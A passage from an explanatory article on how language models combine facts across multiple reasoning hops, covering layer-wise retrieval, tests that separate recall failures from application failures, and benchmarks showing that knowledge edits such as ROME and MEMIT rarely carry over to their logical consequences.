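For this to work, an 86 produced inside the network has to resemble an 86 in the prompt. The researchers compared a bridge entity's hidden state at layer 5 with its hidden state at layer 1 when it appeared in the prompt. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped network and about 0 in the ordinary network, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction and 0 means they have no similarity.

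The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests, because elsewhere the paper reports lower scores for the looped network on questions with a solo first fact. It scored 80% on these when the second fact was paired and 60% when the second fact was also solo. With real facts from Wikidata, the looped network scored 79% when only the second fact was solo and 66% when both were.

Kohli and colleagues independently found the same benefit. A four-layer network never learned to combine solo facts when it ran its layers once. It learned after about 7,000 passes through the training data when it ran them twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran them four times. An ordinary eight-layer network with as much computation as the two-loop version could find the bridge but not the answer. But on longer chains, too many loops made the answers worse. *DiscoLoop* (2026) notes that existing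 looped networks can be slow to train and still generalise imperfectly, and reports near-perfect accuracy from a new design that needs far fewer training steps.

Writing out the reasoning has a similar effect without changing the network, because a written "86" goes back into the network at the first layer.

### How much training each extra hop needs

An ordinary transformer can learn to combine more than two facts, but it needs many more examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". They asked questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Each question started from one of 100 people and used one of 20 relations at each hop, so there were 100 × 20^*k* possible questions with *k* hops. The table shows the smallest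 amount of training they tried that gave at least 80% accuracy on new questions.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

Each extra hop required about ten times as many examples, although those examples made up a smaller share of the possible questions. The requirement may be lower, because the researchers tried only a few amounts. For four hops, for example, accuracy was 6.3% with 1 million examples and 100% with 2 million. On a smaller dataset with ten relations, three hops needed 5 times as many examples as two, and four hops needed 20 times as many.

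Most of this growth came from the number of possible combinations of relations, not from the length of the chain. When the researchers fixed the first two relations in the four-hop questions, 20,000 examples were enough. Models that learned two-hop questions before longer ones needed only 40,000 three-hop examples or 100,000 four-hop examples. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped much less.

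Yao and colleagues also showed mathematically that longer chains eventually require more layers. If a network's attention doesn't depend on which person the question starts from, then for some sets of relations

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *k* the number of hops, *p* the number of bits used to store each number, *d* the length of a hidden state and *H* the number of attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens. For a small GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, hidden states of length 768 and 12 heads, 8*pdH* is about 1.2 million. The formula would therefore require only one layer for every 1.2 million hops, so it sets no practical limit.

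Their experiments are more informative about real networks. In a network that had learned to answer four-hop questions, changing the first bridge entity had its main effect in layer 1, and changing the second had its main effect in layers 2 and 3. Later bridges depended on even higher layers.

### From small networks to large ones

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, finds broad support for the view that different layers handle different parts of the reasoning. But the order of the hops is less clear when large models answer longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions, Llama's final answer became readable at the last token at about layer 4, before the first bridge became readable at the starting entity at nearly layer 6. This reversal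 did not appear on two-hop questions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower layers recall many related facts at once and the upper layers pick out the relevant ones. An answer that appears before its bridge might also come from a shortcut. In either case, models often reach an answer through the three stages of the Tesla example, but not always.

The results from small networks help explain an experiment with a larger model. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could combine an invented fact with a natural one, but not two invented facts it had learned separately. In the mixed questions, such as who created a fictional person's favourite programming language, the invented fact came first and the natural fact second. In the failed questions, which asked about spouses' birthplaces, the second fact was invented and had never been a second hop in training. Zhang and colleagues found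 the same pattern. If their explanation is right, the model should also fail when the natural fact comes first and the invented fact second. For example, it might learn an invented fact about Martin Odersky but be unable to use it when asked about "the creator of Scala".

Frontier models now answer many two-hop questions made from natural facts, as Greenblatt showed in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. This is consistent with the small-network results, because a model that has never seen Tesla's age in the same text as radon may still have had to recall radon from the number 86 in other contexts. Well-known facts probably appear in enough combinations for the upper layers to learn them, while obscure facts may not. Outside researchers can't check this for Gemini 3 Pro, because they can't see its training data or its hidden states.

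But finding the bridge too late can't fully explain why frontier models fail, because filler text improves their scores. Filler adds no layers and doesn't feed 86 back into the first layer, so it must help in some other way, perhaps by giving the model more chances to find the bridge early enough.

The small-network experiments are better at explaining why failures occur than at predicting how often. Zhang and colleagues note that these networks need roughly five two-hop training examples per single fact before they generalise even to new combinations of paired facts. A widely used set of real multi-hop questions has only about 0.5 per fact, so the researchers had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata for their test with real facts. Frontier models learn from far more varied text, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for them.

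### One fact with two routes to it

Asking a model which element has atomic number 86 tests only one way of reaching the fact. The number is in the prompt, so the model can start to look up the element in its earliest layers. If the model has to work out 86 first, it may not be able to retrieve the same fact. In Elga and Rayo's terms, the access table needs separate rows for "86 appears in the text" and "86 is the result of an earlier step".

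This is one way of failing the use criterion. A model might correctly say whether element 86 is a gas, and compare it with element 79, but still not get from Tesla's age to radon. The model's failure can't be explained by it not knowing what element 86 is. But the model can reason from that fact only in some positions, so the fact lacks the full inferential integration that Stich expected of a belief.

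The network may also store a fact twice, and the two copies may not agree. An edit that changes only the copy in the lower layers could change the direct answer while the model still uses the old fact in two-hop questions. Testers should therefore use each fact as both the first and the second step of a two-hop question. To test "element 86 is radon", one question could ask who discovered element 86, which uses the fact first, and another could ask for the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, which uses it second.

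## Telling a failure to recall from a failure to apply

Suppose a model correctly says that marzipan contains almonds, then suggests a marzipan cake for a guest with an almond allergy. To avoid this mistake, the model had to have the fact stored in its weights, retrieve it while choosing a dessert, and conclude from it that the cake was unsafe. The model's correct statement about marzipan is good evidence that the fact was stored, but it doesn't show which of the other two steps failed.

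This was a recall failure if the model didn't retrieve the fact while choosing, and an application failure if it retrieved the fact but still didn't conclude that the cake was unsafe. Having the model list ingredients before it suggests a dish might fix a recall failure, but it wouldn't help a model that already retrieves the ingredients and doesn't use them.

### Five versions of one question

A tester can often tell the two apart by asking about the same item in five ways, each in a new conversation:

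1. Ask for the fact alone: "Which nut is marzipan made from?"
2. Ask the dependent question: "Which of these four desserts is unsafe for a guest with an almond allergy?" One of the four is a marzipan cake, and the names of the desserts don't mention almonds.
3. Ask the model to recall first: "Write down the main ingredients of each dessert, then tell me which one is unsafe."
4. Supply the fact: "Marzipan contains almonds. Which of these four desserts is unsafe?"
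5. Supply the fact and a rule for applying it: "Marzipan contains almonds. A dessert is unsafe for anyone who is allergic to one of its ingredients. Which of these four is unsafe?"

The third version is worth including even for models that reason before they answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four such models and found that they don't do their best reasoning for recalling facts unless the prompt tells them to think step by step.

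| Fact alone | Dependent question | Recall first | Fact supplied | Fact and rule supplied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | No failure, unless the model took a shortcut |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | The fact is missing, or the model can't retrieve it |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Recall failure: the model retrieves the fact only when asked for it |
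| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Recall failure if the model wrote down the wrong ingredients; otherwise unclear |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Application failure that the rule corrects |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Application failure that the rule doesn't correct, another missing fact, or a faulty question |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | A shortcut, or a direct answer marked wrong because of its format |

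A tester can find which fact causes an error on a two-hop question by supplying one fact at a time. For example, a model might be asked which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. If it answers "francium" but changes to "radon" once the prompt gives his age as 86, the trouble is with the age and not with the element.

*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three of these versions, using 287 multiple-choice questions in Korean. The models answered each question with no added information, then with three relevant facts, then with the facts and statements of how they fit together, such as which is the general rule and which the exception. On the easier questions, which required judging whether a single rule covered a case, seven of the eight models scored between 83.3% and 100% when given the facts. On the harder questions, where two or more rules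 competed, accuracy with the facts ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding the statements raised every model's accuracy on these by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points, so some of the remaining errors were application failures.

The researchers prepared the added statements independently of each question, so the statements probably didn't give away the answer. But they kept only questions that a weaker model had got wrong, so the error rates don't show how common application failures are in ordinary use.

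### When unreliable recall looks like a failure to apply

Suppose each question depends on two facts, and a model retrieves each fact 90% of the time, independently of the other. It will retrieve both facts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. Even if it applies them perfectly, it will miss the other 19%, so recall failures alone can explain a shortfall of that size.

Asking for the facts first doesn't remove this problem. If a model retrieves each fact 90% of the time, each fact will pass a majority test on eight answers more than 99% of the time, so nearly every item stays in the calculation and the compositionality gap comes out at about 19%. A second model might retrieve 90% of its facts every time and the other 10% never. The direct questions would remove every item that depends on a fact it never retrieves, leaving a gap of zero. Both models answer 90% of the direct questions correctly,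 so a tester can tell them apart only by asking each question several times.

Researchers should therefore compare the shortfall with what the recall rates predict. If the first model answers 70% of the two-hop questions correctly, it applies the facts in about 86% (70/81) of the cases where it recalls both. This assumes that the two retrievals are independent. The model would recall both facts 90% of the time if the retrievals always failed together and 80% of the time if they never did, so the rate of successful application could be anywhere from 78% to 88%.

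Meng and colleagues report that their model failed up to 18% of two-hop questions even when it had answered both component questions correctly. Random recall lapses about 10% of the time on each fact would be enough to explain that. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports near-total failure on combined questions. Random lapses can't explain this result, because lapses on 3% of the single facts would have caused only about 6% of the combined questions to fail. The cause might still be a recall failure if the network can't look up a friend's birthday from a name it has worked out internally.

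### Finding out whether a fact is stored

A wrong answer to the direct question may mean that the model never learned the fact or that it can't retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* is named for these two possibilities. Calderon and colleagues couldn't look inside commercial models, so they recreated the conditions in which a model had probably learned each fact. They gave the model the text of a Wikipedia article up to just before the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it to continue. In a second version, a question about the fact replaced the unfinished sentence. They counted the fact as encoded, or stored, if the model passed either version. They turned off written reasoning for this test so that models would be less able to work out the answer from other facts.

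A fact counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered all four open questions about it without the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. With thinking turned on, they failed on 11% to 12%. Smaller models more often had not encoded a fact at all. Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights had not encoded 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

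Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. A model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it, but these questions required little deduction.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring rules. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with the same 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently, would seem to encode 99% of the facts and recall only 66%.

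The failures are concentrated in rare facts and in reverse questions, whose answers the models can usually pick out from a list. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. The study is therefore good evidence that recall failures are common.

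Repeating the direct question won't always reveal a stored fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

A small hint sometimes works better. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started the reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one token. A random first token made the models less accurate.

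The right first token also reveals part of the answer, which might help a model guess better. To check, Sok and colleagues compared right first tokens with wrong ones that began the same type of answer and that the model had given equal probability. The models continued more confidently from the right tokens, which suggests that they recognised answers they hadn't been able to start.

### Where errors start in a chain of questions

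A tester can also give a model the component questions but none of the facts. Madhwal and colleagues tried listing all the component questions in one prompt and asking them one at a time. If accuracy rises, the model probably had facts that it wasn't using.

This often happened with the smaller models. On one set of questions, listing the components raised Qwen 2.5 72B's score from 31.7% to 58.5%, but GPT-5.1's only from 84.6% to 87.8%. On the hardest set, GPT-5.1 gained 0.4 points from the list and lost 7.8 when it received the questions one at a time. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that frontier models have already learned to break questions down for themselves. But GPT-5.1 ran with its built-in reasoning turned on, so it could work through the steps before answering. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well it combines facts without writing anything.

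When GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave direct answers that disagreed with their answers from the list, both answers were wrong about 67% of the time. Madhwal and colleagues call these cases knowledge gaps, but a model that has stored a fact and can't retrieve it would produce the same pattern.

One of their examples shows that a wrong component answer can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the Wilshire Grand Center as the tallest building in the state where Yosemite National Park is located. When given the list of questions, which asked for the state and then for the tallest building in California, it answered the second with "Salesforce Tower". Madhwal and colleagues suspect that the correct answer came from a shortcut. The model might also have retrieved the right building in one context and the wrong one in the other.

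Longer chains can show whether errors tend to begin at a particular step. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested models on 967 four-step multiple-choice questions. One question asks which political party in the home country of the author of the play *Candida* was founded X years before 1968, where X is the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven people. The model has to identify the author as Bernard Shaw and his home country as Ireland, calculate that X is 35, and name the party founded in 1933, Fine Gael.

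Even when models answered all four component questions correctly, they got only about 60% of the full questions right without written reasoning. Some of these errors may be failures to recall rather than to apply, since a model that retrieves each of four facts 90% of the time would have all four available only 66% of the time. The component questions were also multiple choice, so the models may have guessed some answers or recognised ones they couldn't have recalled. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 points when all four component answers were right, but made almost no difference when three of the four were wrong, as we would expect if the facts were missing.

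Errors were most common at the fourth step. Without written reasoning, models got it wrong 33.0% of the time when they had to build on their own earlier answers and 28.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the right ones, so inherited mistakes explain less than 5 points of the error rate. Gu and colleagues see this as a bottleneck late in the chain, but in the *Candida* question the last step is also harder, since it requires a subtraction and the founding dates of several parties, while an earlier step only requires knowing who wrote a play. To separate the effect of position from that of difficulty, a tester would have to use the same component question early in some chains and late in others.

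*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that the type of question matters as well as the number of steps. On one step-level measure, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.976 on questions that required looking up two separate facts and comparing them, 0.634 on questions that formed a single chain, and 0.308 on questions that required following two chains and comparing the results.

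A model's written reasoning can reveal application failures that its final answer doesn't show. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly small models all the evidence they needed and had people check 2,598 of their responses step by step. In 132 of the 484 responses with wrong answers, the evidence supported every step, but the reasoning pursued the wrong target, stopped too early or led to a different answer from the one the model submitted.

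For example, Qwen3-8B had to say whether the director of *Please Give* or the director of *Moonstruck* was born first. It wrote down both birth years correctly, concluded that the director of *Moonstruck* was born first, and then answered "Please Give". Supplying more facts couldn't have prevented this error.

### What the added help changes

Putting a fact in the prompt also signals that the fact is relevant. People would rarely write "Marzipan contains almonds" before a question about desserts unless it affected the answer. So if adding the fact corrects the error, the model may have been unable to retrieve it, or may have failed to identify marzipan's ingredients as relevant.

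Teachers face a similar problem with inert knowledge, which a student can state in an exam but doesn't think to use when a problem calls for it. A reminder to think about last week's lesson may be enough to prompt its use, although the reminder contains no new information. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, by contrast, you know what you are looking for but can't produce it. Sok and colleagues note that the first sound of the word often helps.

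A tester can use this difference by adding a hint that contains no facts, such as "Consider what each dessert is made from." If the hint helps as much as supplying the fact, the model could recall and apply the fact but didn't without a reminder. The tester can also make the supplied fact less conspicuous by placing it among true statements about the other desserts.

The same ambiguity affects a study of facts that users mention in conversation. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) examined 722 cases in which a system built on GPT-4o-mini could state a fact about a user when asked but didn't act on it. For instance, it might state that a user has a pollen allergy but fail to account for it when planning a spring picnic. Adding the original conversation to the prompt corrected 30.7% of the cases, which the researchers classed as retrieval failures. Adding a plain statement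 such as "This user has a pollen allergy" corrected another 53.0%, which they attributed to poor comprehension of the conversation. The remaining 16.2% were application failures.

However, the plain statement also makes the allergy much more prominent. In some of the 53.0%, the model may have understood the conversation but not connected the allergy to the picnic. The 16.2% is therefore best treated as a minimum for this system.

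Asking the model to recall first has a different side effect, because writing extra text can improve its answers even when the text contains no useful information. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised its accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of mostly single-fact questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

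The content of a model's reasoning can also affect whether it recalls a fact. Without reasoning, Gemini gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. It gave the right one when the prompt included facts about other kings from its earlier reasoning, but not when filler of similar length replaced those facts. If a model lists ingredients and then picks the right dessert, it may have benefited from the extra computation or from related facts it wrote down. Rerunning the question with filler of the same length helps separate these explanations.

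Recalling first can also introduce errors. On the harder set of questions, Gemini's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

Finally, a model may retrieve a fact and give it some weight, but too little to change the answer. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Washing the car requires bringing it, but six of the models preferred walking. They preferred it less strongly than they did for an errand that didn't require the car, so the need to bring the car did affect them. The short distance had a greater effect, and these models didn't switch to driving until the car wash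 was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

Varying the distance shows how much weight each model gives to the need to bring the car, which a single answer doesn't show. A tester who scored only the answer at 100 metres would conclude that the six models had ignored this need and that the seventh had understood it. But the seventh model only weakly preferred walking even when the errand was a coffee 10 metres away, so giving the need for the car a little weight was enough to make it choose driving.

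## Testing whether an edited fact carries over to its consequences

Knowledge editing makes it easier to tell whether a model uses a fact, because the tester knows what the fact was before and after the edit. Suppose an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. If the model uses the new fact, its answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. A memorised link between the office and Carrie Johnson would produce the old answer, so the tester won't mistake this kind of shortcut for use of the new fact. The tester can also list in advance which other answers should change and which should not.

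### How ROME rewrites one association

Some editing methods start by looking for where a network stores a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this by running the same prompt three times. They ran "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, then again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which tends to stop the model from answering "Seattle". In the third run they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the normal run.

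They repeated this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came from the part of the layer that transforms each token separately, and little of it from attention.

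That part of the layer contains two matrices, or grids of weights. Meng and colleagues treat the second as a store of keys and values. The numbers that represent "Space Needle" go in as a key, and the numbers that come out, the value, carry what the model has learned about it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), moves the Space Needle to Paris in three steps:

1. Find the key by placing the name "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averaging the numbers that reach the second matrix at the name's last token.
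2. Search for a value that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" but leaves its completions of "The Space Needle is a" much as they were.
3. Change the matrix so that the key produces the new value.

If *W* is the old matrix, *k* the key and *v* the new value, the new matrix is

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Here *C* summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k* gives exactly *v*. For another subject with key *k*′, the output shifts by Λ times (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*′, which is small if the two keys have little in common.

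ROME edits one layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as the default for GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model used in many editing studies. On a standard test, ROME got GPT-2 XL to state 99.8% of the new facts. But ROME ties each change to the key for one subject. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, a question about Prince's siblings reaches that key, but a question about the new sibling's siblings starts from a different key, and ROME doesn't update the answer.

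### One edit and six kinds of question

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests edited models with six kinds of question about facts related to an edit. They illustrate the six kinds with an edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe to Prince's siblings.

| Criterion | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
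| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession is now a right answer |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
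| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Both kinds of compositionality are two-hop questions. The edited fact is the first hop in compositionality I and the second hop in compositionality II.

Cohen and colleagues say the benchmark has 5,000 edits, but the three groups they list add up to 4,000: 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. Each edit has between 19 and 27 questions on average. The researchers counted an edit only if the model then stated the new fact, and they kept only questions whose original answers the model already knew. For example, before asking about someone's new siblings, they checked that the model could name the children of that person's new mother. This left 29% of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2 and 94% of those about popular subjects for GPT-3, so different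 models were scored on different questions.

The researchers compared ROME with two other methods that change weights. MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once across several layers, while MEND trains a second network to compute the changes. The table shows accuracy on GPT-2, averaged over the three groups.

| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
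|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

Across all the models, these methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Subject aliasing raised these averages, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every case. Accuracy on logical generalisation was especially low for popular subjects. With ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of these questions right for random facts but only 5.5% for popular subjects, perhaps because a popular subject has many more connected facts to update.

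In-context editing, a much simpler method, usually did better. It leaves the weights unchanged and begins the prompt with the new fact, as in "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince". On random facts, it averaged 82.5% with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, compared with 48.7% for ROME. But on compositionality I for recent facts, GPT-NeoX scored 54.3% with ROME and 29.0% with in-context editing.

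A wrong answer after an edit may not mean the model is still using the old fact. Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and editing method. When LLaMA failed after a ROME edit, it gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases. It avoided answering in 45%, with text such as "unknown", and gave some other wrong answer or unrelated text in the remaining 34.5%. Testers should count old answers separately from other errors, since only the old answers suggest that the edit had no effect on the question.

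### Longer chains of facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested edits with questions that require combining two to four facts. They built chains of facts from Wikidata and kept only those in which GPT-J could state every fact. They then changed between one and four facts in each chain and worked out the new final answer. The dataset has 9,218 items with invented changes, and they used 3,000 of these in their experiments. Another 1,868 items use real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as a country getting a new head of government.

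These are the results for GPT-J on the invented changes, with the edits for one item made at a time:

| Method | Edited facts stated | Items with every fact stated | Multi-hop, answering at once | Multi-hop, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original facts) | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Finetuning one layer | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
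| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

GPT-J was already poor at combining facts before editing. It answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly, a compositionality gap of 59.5%, and this is the fair baseline for the edited model. After MEMIT, it stated every fact for 91.3% of the items but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly, so the gap was at least 92%.

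The scoring method also inflates these results, because the benchmark asks each question in three wordings and counts the item as right if the model answers any of them correctly. A model with an independent 20% chance of answering each wording correctly would score 49%. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) also counts each wording separately, which avoids this problem.

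Without written reasoning, the results for real changes were no better. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, GPT-J stated 100% of the new facts, but its multi-hop accuracy fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. Accuracy was higher with MEND, at 16.0% without written reasoning and 38.2% with it.

Zhong and colleagues also proposed an alternative called MeLLo, which stores the edits as sentences outside the model. The model splits the question into smaller ones and gives a tentative answer to each. Software then finds the most similar stored edit, and the model changes its answer if the edit contradicts it. GPT-J scored 38.9% on the invented changes when only one item's edits were stored, but 14.2% when the edits for all 3,000 items were stored, partly because the software had to find the right sentence among many more.

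### Edits that contain the final answer

In most of the 3,000 MQuAKE items, one of the edits already contains the answer to the question. One example changes the creator of the film character WALL-E to James Watt and the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing, then asks in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The right answer is Beijing, which is in the second edit. *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) gives another example, in which the edits make Lou Pearlman a citizen of India and Taloga the capital of India, and the question asks for the capital of Pearlman's country.

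If a method puts these edits in the prompt, the model can pick out "Beijing" or "Taloga" without following the chain. In *Reason-KE++*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that an edit's new object is also the final answer in 1,852 of the 3,000 items (62%). They scored several methods on the full set and on these leaked items. Since the set has 1,000 items for each number of hops, we can calculate the approximate score on the other 1,148.

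| Method | All 3,000 items | 1,852 leaked items | Other 1,148 items (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 43.5% | 56.8% | 22% |
| EditCoT | 62.6% | 64.3% | 60% |
| RAE | 78.8% | 95.0% | 53% |
| Reason-KE++ | 98.4% | 99.6% | 97% |

Two later methods, EditCoT and RAE, also leave the model's weights unchanged. Reason-KE++ trains a 7-billion-parameter model to read the edits in its prompt, split the question into steps and answer them in order.

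The leak seems to have made some earlier methods, especially RAE, look much better than they were. But not all of the difference comes from copying. When an edit supplies the last fact in the chain, the model has one fewer fact to recall from its weights, so these items may be easier even for a model that follows every step. The poor results for editing weights are still valid, because leaked answers can't have raised a score of 7% by much.

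The 3,000-item set had another problem when researchers made all the edits at once, because an edit for one item could change the right answer to another. Zhong and colleagues corrected this in September 2024, so earlier scores for large batches of edits aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

### Editing the first hop or the second

The two lookups tend to happen at different depths in the network, so editing a single layer may change one but not the other. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* by using ROME to edit different layers of GPT-J.

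The researchers illustrate the test with the question "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" A first-hop edit might make the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, so the answer becomes France. A second-hop edit might move the Burj Khalifa to Spain. They tested 240 items with first-hop edits and 359 with second-hop edits, and had the model answer without written reasoning. The "direct" columns show how often the model stated the edited fact when the researchers reworded the question.

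| Layers edited | First-hop edit, direct | First-hop edit, two-hop | Second-hop edit, direct | Second-hop edit, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

Editing layer 5 worked better for the first hop, and editing layer 20 worked better for the second, even though the model stated far fewer of the layer 20 edits when asked directly. The second-hop result fits the view that a fact has to be available in the upper layers to serve as a second hop. It also means that a correct direct answer after an edit to layer 5 is very weak evidence that the model can use the new fact for the second hop.

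He and colleagues then wrote the same fact into six layers, as the last row shows. This nearly doubled average two-hop accuracy, from 16.1% to 31.6%, but all of the improvement came from second-hop edits, where the edited object is itself the final answer. A model that had become too likely to output "Spain" would get these questions right without reasoning. There is some evidence that this happened, because edited models sometimes gave the edited answer whatever the question was. After second-hop edits to six layers, the model correctly stated only 50.1% of the unedited first facts, compared with 74.9% after edits to layer 5 alone. On a separate test of whether edits left unrelated facts intact, the score fell from 76.3 to 17.0 out of 100.

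A tester can also ask a question whose answer the edit shouldn't change. After an edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the model should still say that the Shanghai Tower is in China. If it says Spain, then its answer of "Spain" when asked which country has the world's tallest building is poor evidence that it used the edited fact.

### Which neighbouring facts should change or stay

In June 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues measured these two kinds of failure together in an analysis of RippleEdits, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They divided the facts around each edit into those that should change with it and those that should stay the same. If a footballer moves to a new team, for example, the league he plays in may change but his nationality should not.

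Across five methods of editing GPT-J's weights, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly. But the model went from a right answer to a wrong one on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. These errors were more common when a fact's key was close to the key of the edited fact, as we would expect from ROME's formula, though the researchers note that this is only a correlation.

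Their own method computes the new values for the edited fact and its consequences together, and limits changes that would disturb facts that should stay the same. It skips an edit if the computed values seem unlikely to produce the intended answers, which happened for 3.7% of requested edits to Llama 3 8B. On that model, it scored 72.1% on logical generalisation and 58.2% on the two kinds of compositionality combined, compared with 53.8% and 37.3% for ROME. Relation specificity rose from 36.1% to 72.4%.

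Huang and colleagues gave every method the implied facts to edit as well, so these figures don't show how well a single edit spreads. An earlier study, *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), took rules from Wikidata, such as "a person's mother is their father's spouse". If an edit made Carol the father of Alice, the software prompted the model for Carol's spouse and then edited Alice's mother to match. Editing the implied facts too raised MEMIT's logical generalisation on Llama 3 8B from 18.6% to 58.7%, close to the 58.3% that MEMIT scored in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

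The best estimate of how often MEMIT's edits carry over to their logical consequences, without editing the consequences too, is therefore closer to 19% than to 58%. Editing the consequences is useful for correcting a model's answers. But the software computes those consequences before the edit, so a right answer about Alice's mother may not depend on the new fact about her father.

### Edits that leave their consequences open

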